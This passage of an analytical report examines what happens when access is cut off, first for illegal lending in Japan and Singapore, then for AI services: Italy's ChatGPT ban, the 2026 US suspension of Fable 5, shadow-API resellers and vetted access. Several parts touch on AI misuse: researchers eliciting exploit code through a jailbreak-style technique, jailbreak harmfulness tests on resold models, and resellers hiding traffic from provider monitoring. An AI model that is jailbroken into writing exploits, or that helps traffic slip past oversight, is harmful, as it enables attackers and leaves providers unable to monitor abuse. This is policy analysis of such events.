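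Of the 5,000 people in the main 2026 survey, 765 (15%) had used an unregistered lender. The researchers deliberately recruited many recent borrowers, who made up 54% of the sample but only about 6% of the population, so the 15% figure does not apply to Japanese adults as a whole.

The survey's question about why people used these lenders is more useful. The most common reason was that a legal lender had refused them because they had reached their borrowing limit (21.4%). Some were refused before reaching a limit (20.7%) or could not borrow legally because they had fallen behind on earlier loans (18.8%). People could choose several reasons, so between 21% and 61% gave at least one of these three. People also said that the process was simple (18.6%), that they expected to get the money quickly (16.2%) or that they wanted to hide the loan from their family (13.1%).

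Much of the demand for illegal loans in Japan comes from people excluded from legal credit, but some customers had other motives, and a higher cap might not bring them back to legal lenders. Some of the refusals may also be unrelated to the reform, since lenders refuse people who miss payments with or without a cap. The share refused at their limit fell from 36.3% to 21.4% in two years.

### Inside Singapore's loan-shark market

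The most detailed data on illegal loans come from Singapore. Leong and colleagues used a survey of 1,090 people who had taken out 11,032 loans from loan sharks between 2009 and 2016. The researchers hired 48 interviewers who had been involved in the illegal market. The interviewers approached borrowers near the places where lenders worked, paid them to take part and gave them an extra incentive to show evidence such as text messages and repayment notes. These methods probably made the data far more reliable than a telephone poll would have.

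Licensed moneylenders in Singapore can charge up to 4% a month, or 48% a year, but all the borrowers said they couldn't get a legal loan. About 90% of them gambled, and most of the loans were for gambling.

Nearly every loan had the same terms, set by a cartel of about ten criminal syndicates. On a S$1,000 loan, the borrower owed six weekly payments of S$200. The lender deducted the first payment from the loan, so the borrower received S$800 and paid S$1,000 over the next five weeks. The interest was 25% over five weeks, or 261% a year.

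If the borrower missed a payment, the lender returned all the earlier payments except one and started the loan again. For example, someone who had paid S$600 and then missed a week would get S$400 back, lose S$200 and owe six new payments. These lost payments were the lenders' main source of profit. Borrowers repaid only about 15% of loans on time but eventually repaid 97.5%. Lenders also harassed borrowers who missed payments, by means ranging from threatening messages to property damage.

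In 2014, the police began a crackdown that drove many lenders out of the market. Spending on police staff rose 27%. The table compares average loans in the last full year before the crackdown with those in the year after it began.

| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the borrower asked for | S$1,848 | S$911 |
| Amount lent | S$1,507 | S$426 |
| Cartel's quoted interest rate | 19.5% | 35.3% |
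| Missed payments per loan | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Weeks to repay | 13.1 | 19.2 |
| Loans with harassment | 48% | 89% |

The annual rate rose from 261% to 562% by the paper's calculation. The real increase may be larger, because the weekly payment on a S$1,000 loan also rises from S$200 to S$350 in the paper's model.

Leong and colleagues modeled borrowers and lenders to estimate what would have happened without the crackdown. In the model, a borrower decides how much to ask for and chooses between three previous lenders, one new lender and no loan. The lender then grants all, part or none of the request and decides how severely to harass the borrower over missed payments. More severe harassment makes the borrower try harder to repay, but it takes more of the lender's time and increases the risk of arrest. Lenders prefer smaller loans when harassment is more burdensome, so the researchers could infer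 how burdensome it was from the amounts granted.

In the model, the crackdown reduced the total amount lent by 48.6% and lenders' profits by 67.7%. Without the cartel's rate increase, lenders would barely have broken even. Borrowers' benefit from the loans fell by 12.4%. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Law Enforcement in the Illegal Money Lending Market* (Pavanini, Leong and colleagues, 2022), reported a similar fall in lending but a smaller fall in profits, 52.2%. The profit figure therefore seems to depend more on the model's setup than the lending figure does.

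Like the index in the Kenyan study, the measure of benefit to borrowers reflects what borrowers wanted when they took out the loan. However, the median borrower was so impatient that they valued a dollar received a year later at about seven cents today.

The crackdown therefore reduced illegal lending, but the remaining loans became more expensive and the lenders more violent. In the 2015 and 2016 interviews, 95% of the borrowers reported two further loans from loan sharks. Enforcement against outside providers can lower the displacement rate while raising the relative harm.

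The study measures the effect of a police crackdown, not of a change in Singapore's legal cap, so it can't show whether the cap had created the market. Leong and colleagues suggest that a higher cap could take customers away from the syndicates. In their model, lenders lose the most when borrowers with a middling ability to repay leave, because these borrowers miss enough payments to be profitable but don't need constant harassment. However, Leong and colleagues remove these borrowers from the model without examining whether a licensed lender would accept them. A lender that can't threaten its customers might still refuse someone who gambles and usually pays late, even if the law allowed it to charge more than 48%.

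## Sudden cutoffs of AI services in 2023 and 2026

Software developers' use of AI is easier to study than loan sharks' lending because many developers post their code online with timestamps, and routing platforms, which pass developers' requests to competing AI models, publish usage figures for each model. Researchers can therefore treat two sudden cutoffs of AI services as natural experiments, events outside their control that change what people have access to. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in April 2023, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable worldwide in June 2026.

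### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and it took effect the next day. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to these concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, all users of GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. The study used a difference-in-differences design to compare output on the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with output on the Monday and Tuesday after it. It reported that the Italian developers' output fell by around 50% on the two days after the ban and then recovered.

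The 50% drop applies only to the chance that a developer published a release (a finished version of a program that others can download), and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample included roughly 960 of them, so about 12 fewer people published a release each day. Their total activity and the amount of code they submitted did not change significantly. Developers with no listed organisation showed no effect on any measure.

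A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper. It followed 36,374 developers and added Spain to the comparison countries. The main measure was now whether a developer had produced any output on a given day, such as submitting code or resolving a reported problem. The ban had no systematic effect on this measure for experienced developers (those who had opened their accounts before 2017). For less experienced developers, the chance of any output rose by 2.4 percentage points from about 24%, a relative increase of 10%.

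The 2024 paper also repeated the test on releases and got the same result. The fall in releases therefore seems real, but not all of Italian developers' work fell by half.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by giving them faulty code that took a long time to fix. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. If they are right, some users lost nothing of value when the ban took effect, at least in the first few days. AI models now write code far better than they did in 2023, so a similar ban today would probably hurt developers much more.

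### Getting around the Italian block

The simplest way around the ban was a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches for VPNs in Italy with an estimate based on other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, searches were 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The scale is relative to Italy's own search activity, so it doesn't show how many people searched.

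Use of Tor, free software that hides a user's location, increased less. The number of Italians connecting through Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The researchers could not get daily figures on how many people actually used a VPN.

The 2023 paper concludes that developers recovered because they had found ways around the ban. This is plausible, but the people searching for VPNs may not have been the developers in the sample, and many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices. One result in the 2024 paper also doesn't fit a full recovery. Over the first four working days of the ban, experienced developers became about a fifth less likely to close a reported problem in their code. Over the first two days, the estimated fall was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. If the developers had all regained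 access by Wednesday, the four-day estimate should have been smaller than the two-day one.

Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still using OpenAI's service, with the same filters and monitoring. This is evasion rather than displacement to an outside provider, and it does not raise the risk of misuse. Payday lenders in North Carolina did something similar when they kept lending under an out-of-state bank's name after the law changed. But evasion still defeated the purpose of the ban, because OpenAI continued to receive these users' data.

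Neither paper measured how many Italians switched to a different chatbot, so they provide no estimate of the displacement rate under the ban. But the searches suggest that many people quickly look for a way back to a familiar service when it is still running abroad.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic switched both models off everywhere, so users could not get around the cutoff with a VPN. The government's order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after the models' release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration explained the order by saying hostile actors might "jailbreak" the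 models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities and could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, an attacker could have got the same help from several other models on the day of the order.

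The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so some of the restriction continued after the order ended.

This cutoff is harder to study than Italy's because it left no comparison group. If Anthropic had been able to suspend only foreign nationals, as the order required, researchers could have compared them with American users. Instead, they can only compare usage before and after 12 June, and a major competitor launched a new model four days later, which could also have affected usage.

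### Did Fable 5's users move to GLM?

The competitor was Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and the model was GLM-5.2. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* argues that Z.ai took the customers Anthropic lost. It uses daily figures from OpenRouter, a large routing platform, and measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word.

The table gives each company's share of tokens from the post. The last column shows approximate changes, calculated by multiplying these shares by the post's weekly totals of 29 trillion tokens for 9–15 June and 32 trillion for 23–29 June.

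| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (Fable 5 launched, then suspended) | 23–29 June | Change in weekly tokens, second week to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 trillion |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +2.1 trillion |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +0.6 trillion |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | about 0 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 trillion |
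| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 trillion |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 trillion |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points in two weeks, but its volume fell only from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens. Even if GLM had picked up all the lost volume, it would make up just 15% of GLM's 2.1 trillion tokens.

A more generous calculation assumes that, without the order, Anthropic would have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market and handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June. The shortfall of 1 trillion equals about 46% of GLM's volume. But 20.7% was Anthropic's share in the week Fable 5 launched, when many people were presumably trying it out. Using the previous week's share of 19.1%, the shortfall equals about 22% of GLM's volume. Anthropic's volume at the end of June was about a fifth higher than before the launch.

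These percentages show how much of GLM's growth the order could explain. They are not displacement rates, which would require knowing how much Fable 5 use the order stopped. Later data allow a rough estimate of that amount. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the payments company Ramp, reports that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens Ramp's business customers bought from Anthropic in the month after the model's return. If Fable 5's share of Anthropic tokens on OpenRouter was similar in June, the order stopped about 0.36 trillion tokens a week. Moving all of that to GLM, token for token, would explain about a sixth of GLM's volume. The order's contribution could be larger if Fable 5 was more popular in its first week, or if some customers lost trust in Anthropic and stopped using its other models too.

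The daily figures are stronger evidence against the post's conclusion. Before the order, developers sent about 63 billion tokens a day to GLM-5.1, the older version. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, they sent 50 billion. GLM's traffic surged only when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on Tuesday, reaching 262 billion tokens that day and 600 billion on Wednesday. But developers may have been looking for a replacement since Friday and found GLM-5.1 too weak, in which case the order would have given GLM-5.2 a larger audience.

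Other Chinese models have grown just as quickly without an American cutoff. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Tencent's newly launched Hy4 Flash handled 10.2 of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or nearly 5%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The blog post puts GLM-5.2's first-week share at 4.7%. It also cites RAND figures, reported by Reuters, in which Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

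GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper than Fable 5, at $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50 (Fortune, 2026). Because the chart counts tokens, this price difference makes a switch look bigger. $100 would buy 2 million output tokens from Fable 5 or nearly 23 million from GLM-5.2, so a customer who switched on the same budget would add over 11 times as many tokens to GLM as they took from Anthropic.

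The rest of the table gives further reasons for doubt. MiniMax, a Chinese company that no government had cut off, lost more of its share than Anthropic did. OpenAI gained nearly twice as many tokens as Anthropic lost, so it could have absorbed all of Fable 5's former users. A switch to OpenAI would not count as displacement, because OpenAI answers to the same government.

The five Chinese companies' combined share fell slightly, from 67.6% in the week of the order to 65.8% in the last week of June. There is therefore little sign that the order pushed large numbers of developers towards Chinese models, which should have raised this share. However, the listed companies account for only 95% of tokens in the last week, so growth at an unlisted Chinese company could change the result.

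### Errors and gaps in the OpenRouter figures

The blog post mistakenly says that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the ban, when the gap was four days. Its weekly figure of 0% for GLM in early June is also wrong because it leaves out GLM-5.1, which was handling around 0.4 trillion tokens a week. Including GLM-5.1 makes GLM's growth slightly smaller, which raises the 15% and 46% estimates to about 17% and 51%.

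The post also seems to cover only part of OpenRouter's traffic. According to DigitalToday, the platform reported 47.1 trillion tokens for the week ending 15 June, compared with 29 trillion in the post. The post counts only the text users send, not the models' answers, which may explain some of the difference. OpenRouter's own total grew by less than 6% that week, while the post's total grew by about 20%. The 46% estimate depends on the post measuring market growth correctly, so it could be well off.

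OpenRouter covers only a small part of the AI market. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude companies' own APIs and apps, cloud platforms and models that customers run on their own machines. The data would not include a Claude subscriber who lost Fable 5 and opened Opus 4.8 instead, or someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it privately.

OpenRouter's customers also probably switch models more readily than a company that has built its software around Claude, because they already pay for a service that makes switching easy. The displacement rate for a typical business customer may therefore be lower than any estimate based on OpenRouter's figures.

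The public data gives token counts by model, not by customer, so it can't show whether the people who stopped using Claude started using GLM, or whether anyone who switched had harmful intentions. OpenRouter could answer the first question by tracking the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June.

### The earlier rise of Chinese models

Chinese models had been gaining users for more than a year before the order. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports, based on CNBC figures, that their share of OpenRouter traffic had been above 30% every week since 8 February 2026 and had reached 46%. The average for the previous year was 11%. Park, writing about the same CNBC investigation, puts the share at 4.5% for the first half of 2025.

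By Yicai Global's count, Chinese models have handled more tokens than American ones every week since about the start of May, six weeks before the order. The count appears to include only the most-used models. In the week of 16–22 November, the top nine handled about 130 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and Yicai Global does not say who made the other models. The Chinese lead could be smaller if American usage is spread across more models.

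eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites an estimate that American companies using OpenRouter sent 63% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Fable 5 had been back since 1 July, so its absence can't explain the high share. The estimate is well above CNBC's peak of 46%, presumably because the two sources count different customers.

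Companies that have switched mostly cite cost. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions of dollars. Fortune reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees' work to Kimi and GLM. Many firms run the Chinese models on American hosts, which keeps their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

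With Chinese models already spreading this quickly, some of GLM's growth in late June would probably have happened without the order.

### Whether customers came back

Anthropic's sales recovered quickly after the order, which suggests that it did not drive away many customers for good. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order. But by July Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May.

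Ramp's data on American businesses are consistent with this. The share paying for Anthropic's products rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5% in July, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts it at 43.8% in August. Companies buying AI for the first time were still choosing American providers. Only 6.1% of businesses that used AI were paying for platforms that offer open-weight models, up 0.2 points from June. These figures count customers rather than spending, so they would not reflect a company keeping its Claude subscription but moving most of its work elsewhere.

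Some of the business Anthropic lost in June may have gone to OpenAI. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which is based on card payments, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. The two companies still dominated spending.

Customers came back to Anthropic more than to Fable 5, which accounted for only about 11% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8, the model recommended in the error message during the suspension, accounted for 28% in July, according to figures quoted by Willison. Hammond's sources say Fable 5 sold slowly mainly because of its price and because older models were good enough for most work.

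A requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days also discouraged some businesses from using Fable 5. Hammond says the Trump administration imposed the rule, but Anthropic described it in a statement on the day of the order as its own policy, adopted to help investigate jailbreaks. Either way, low use of Fable 5 after July is not good evidence that the suspension drove people away.

GLM-5.2 kept its users too. Developers were sending it about 300 billion tokens a day in late June, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts the figure at around 570 billion later in the summer. If most of them had only been waiting for Fable 5 to return, usage should have fallen in July. Some may have tried GLM-5.2 during the suspension and stayed. Others would have come for the price anyway, and overall usage of Chinese models on OpenRouter grew sevenfold between March and August.

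By November, Chinese and American models seemed to be doing different kinds of work. The leading Chinese models handled nearly six times as many tokens as the leading American ones. But in software implementation, the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and the runner-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, received 10% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). This fits with developers using cheap models for routine work and expensive ones for harder tasks, which would make the two partly complements.

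The best evidence of recovery comes from American businesses, but the order was aimed at foreigners, who have more reason to worry about another cutoff. At a G7 meeting in June, President Macron of France suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might "flip the switch", according to a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026). Hammond reports that by August price and performance had become more important than political uncertainty, but the article is mainly about customers in the United States. A European government or bank might respond to the June order only when its current contract expires, possibly years after the order ended.

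## Regional blocks, customer vetting and unofficial resellers

Customers who lost Fable 5 could wait for it because it was back within three weeks, but customers facing a block with no end date don't have that option. A lasting block also gives rival companies time to market to the people it cuts off, and resellers time to set up businesses.

### OpenAI's block on China

China has long blocked the ChatGPT app, but until mid-2024 developers there could still use OpenAI's models through the API, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of these developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* lists mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the unsupported places.

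Chinese AI companies made offers to these customers within days. TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) reports that Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens and Alibaba's cloud division 22 million. Tencent's cloud division offered 100 million, according to Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*. Sources differ on whether Baidu offered 50 million tokens or as many as the customer had been using at OpenAI. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba promised to help customers migrate at a discount.

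In Illinois, the exempt banks hardly wanted the borrowers that the interest cap cut off. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, offered free tokens to attract OpenAI's customers, which makes a high displacement rate more likely. But neither OpenAI nor its rivals seem to have published how many customers accepted. Even that number could overstate switching, since a developer could collect free tokens from several companies and use none of them. Some customers would also have switched without a block, since Alibaba was already selling its Qwen-plus model for much less than GPT-4, according to Daily Sabah (2024).

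It is also unclear whether a developer in Shanghai who moved from OpenAI to Baidu ended up with a less safe provider. Baidu had to follow China's rules on security assessments and content, but that supervision would not reassure a user who wanted to keep data away from the Chinese government.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in China, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, September 2025) extended the ban to those subsidiaries. The new rule applies to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, "regardless of where they operate", as RTÉ quotes it. A Singapore firm wholly owned by a Beijing company would lose access, while a joint venture with a 40% Chinese stake could keep it.

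TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue are at stake. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect. All three develop their own AI models, so they had an obvious alternative to Anthropic's.

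Anthropic's rule does not seem to have stopped all use at these companies. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The ban would have had little purpose if nobody at Alibaba could still use the tool ten months after the rule. But it could have been a precaution, and it doesn't show how many employees were using Claude.

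Whether displacement defeats the rule depends on what Anthropic was trying to prevent. Anthropic wanted to limit Beijing's use of its technology for military and intelligence purposes, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). It also worried about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. A Chinese company that switches to a weaker Chinese model has less capability to pass on to the military and no Claude answers to learn from. Relative harm is therefore below 1 for both concerns, and the rule can succeed even if every customer moves. That advantage shrinks as Chinese models catch up, which may happen faster if those customers now pay Chinese developers instead of Anthropic.

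### What unofficial resellers deliver

Some people in blocked regions buy access to American models from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". The sellers do not disclose where their answers come from, whereas OpenRouter names the company that runs each model.

The researchers found the resellers through academic papers with published code. They started with two major AI conferences in 2024, where 92 projects used AI models through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, mostly by authors in China and other places with restricted access.

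Both conferences had accepted their papers before OpenAI's block took effect in July 2024, so the block probably did not create this market. Many of the authors were in places that OpenAI had never officially supported. Resellers also charge less than the official price, which attracts customers who aren't blocked. The 23% figure therefore doesn't measure displacement. Researchers may also use resellers more or less often than businesses do.

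Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in depth at each of three of the more popular services. They used fingerprinting software, which sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. The table separates the American models from those of DeepSeek, which people in China can use officially.

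| Closest match | American models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model | 11 | 2 |
| A larger or newer model from the same company | 4 | 0 |
| An older or less capable model from the same company | 0 | 3 |
| A small model from another company | 3 | 1 |
| Total tests | 18 | 6 |

The 46% figure overstates how often customers paid for a good American model and got a cheap substitute. That seems to have happened in three of 18 tests. Two services sold something resembling a small Zhipu model as GPT-5, and one sold something resembling a small Alibaba model as GPT-4o-mini. In four other tests, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a dishonest seller has little reason to supply. Some of these four may be errors by the fingerprinting software. When the researchers tried it on models they ran themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model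 was the one claimed, but they tested only six setups.

A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good answers. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though all three matched the model's fingerprint. On legal questions, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. The similar medical scores could mean that the resellers shared a supplier or a faulty setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

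Most other models lost much less accuracy on the medical and legal questions. The average drop across the three models tested on those questions was 15 to 17 points, nearly all of it due to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On science and mathematics questions, the average drop ranged from 2.6 points at the best service to 9.8 at the worst.

The resold models were not consistently easier to misuse. Zhang and colleagues tried several known jailbreaks and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. On one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67. Whatever made the resold versions worse at medicine may also have made them worse at answering harmful requests. GPT-5-mini scored higher at one reseller (0.04) than officially (0.02), but both scores are very low.

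A reseller that passes requests on to OpenAI leaves the model's safety training in place, as a VPN did for Italians in 2023. But OpenAI sees only the reseller's account, which may carry the traffic of thousands of people, so it can't easily find and remove one abuser. If the reseller secretly substitutes an open-weight model, OpenAI can't monitor the requests at all, and the customer doesn't know they have changed provider.

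Resellers can read their customers' data, but the audit did not examine what they do with it. Individuals with no verifiable identity operated 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A customer whose data leaks may find nobody to hold responsible.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, people and companies can use a service only after the provider, sometimes together with a government, has approved them. The checks can cover a person's identity, a company's ownership or the kind of work the company does.

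In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI scaled back the release in response. Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned on similar terms, and in early July only some "trusted" American organisations could use it, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

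Lists like these exclude foreign companies, even well-intentioned ones. They also tend to favour large organisations that the government already knows. A small security firm in Dublin might need Mythos 5 more than a large American bank does, because it has fewer staff to look for vulnerabilities by hand.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a model that is good at hacking, and 20 of them are criminals. Vetting catches 18 of the criminals but also wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else, or 499 people. A third of the 499 and half of the 18 then download an open-weight model instead. That is about 175 people, 95% of them harmless. Because the other half of the 18 criminals give up, vetting still reduces harm unless those who switch do more than twice as much harm with the open-weight model as they would have done with the original.

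GLM-5.2 may already be good enough for many users who are refused access to other models. Kitson reports that it matched the leading American models on some cybersecurity benchmarks. Legitimate defenders who aren't on an approved list may turn to it, as Hugging Face did, because they can't wait weeks for approval during an attack. But attackers can download it too, which limits how much harm vetting can prevent.

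### Bans on DeepSeek

When a government restricts a Chinese service, the nearest alternative is often an American one with more safeguards. Several American states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, beginning with Texas and New York. Virginia followed on 11 February with an order that, according to LexBlog, covers state employees' work devices, contractors who use state equipment, and anyone on a state-run wireless network. Virginians can still use DeepSeek on their own phones with their own connections.

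The federal government went further in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. The order doesn't affect private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

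The department's main worry was that sensitive information could reach China. This is a real risk if an agency sends requests to DeepSeek's own servers. It is much smaller if an American company runs DeepSeek's weights in the United States, but the order seems to cover many products built that way too. An agency that replaces such a product with an American model may gain little privacy and pay considerably more.

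*As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that after the state bans, DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter doubled from about 9% in January 2026 to 18% in June. Ramp also listed DeepSeek among its fastest-growing software vendors in June. The bans did not stop DeepSeek's growth among private developers, but they were never meant to. Judging whether they worked would require figures on state employees, who may have switched to an approved model or to DeepSeek on a personal phone.

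The effect of the federal order is even harder to judge. Chinese models as a group were well ahead of American ones on OpenRouter in November, but most customers there are private developers whom the order doesn't cover. The order's dates could also mislead researchers, because the government published it in October but had originally released it on 24 July, and the ban on purchases took effect at once. A study that compared September with November might therefore count agencies that had already removed DeepSeek as still using it. North Carolina's payday ban has the opposite timing problem, because lenders there kept operating for years after the official date.

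A ban that covered private companies would have larger effects. The startup Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 90% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek. Li reports that before the switch, Lindy was spending more on Anthropic than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. If a ban sent Lindy back to Claude at the old prices, its model costs would rise about tenfold. It might instead choose another cheap open-weight model, if the ban left one available, or offer its customers less.

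### China considers limits of its own

Most of the displacement described so far depends on Chinese companies continuing to supply foreigners. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

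About ten days later, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about security and control. Some observers concluded that the question was settled, but Webster's view in August was that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

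On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry followed with a formal proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents, to China's list of controlled exports, but exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Until a final version takes effect, companies have to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

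According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running a Chinese model on overseas servers if the model contains restricted technology, but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. One stated purpose is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own, which is close to the reason Washington gave for restricting Anthropic's models.

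So far the rules have not cut off the supply. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that companies can continue selling abroad "as usual". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply if it wanted to. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

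A strict final rule could block the release of newer weights, but it could not recall GLM-5.2 or any other weights that people have already downloaded. Those existing copies would fall further behind the best hosted models unless developers in other countries released something comparable. As they fell behind, American restrictions would probably push fewer people to other models, and those who needed the latest capabilities would have the most trouble finding a substitute.

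The exemption for online access could also change where displaced users go. If Chinese companies keep their best weights in China and sell only API access, an American startup that now runs a Chinese model on an American host would have to send its data to a Chinese company's service. That would be worse for the startup's privacy but could help prevent misuse, because the Chinese company could monitor requests and close an abuser's account.

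## Workplace bans and age limits

Workplace bans and age limits mostly affect office workers and teenagers. Unlike developers, these groups don't leave public code and token counts, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys, interviews and Reddit posts.

### Employees who break their employer's rules

The largest university-led survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. According to TechInformed, it covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

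*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on unapproved AI agents on company computers, summarises survey results in which 44% of respondents admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used it. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools the employer provided (42%).

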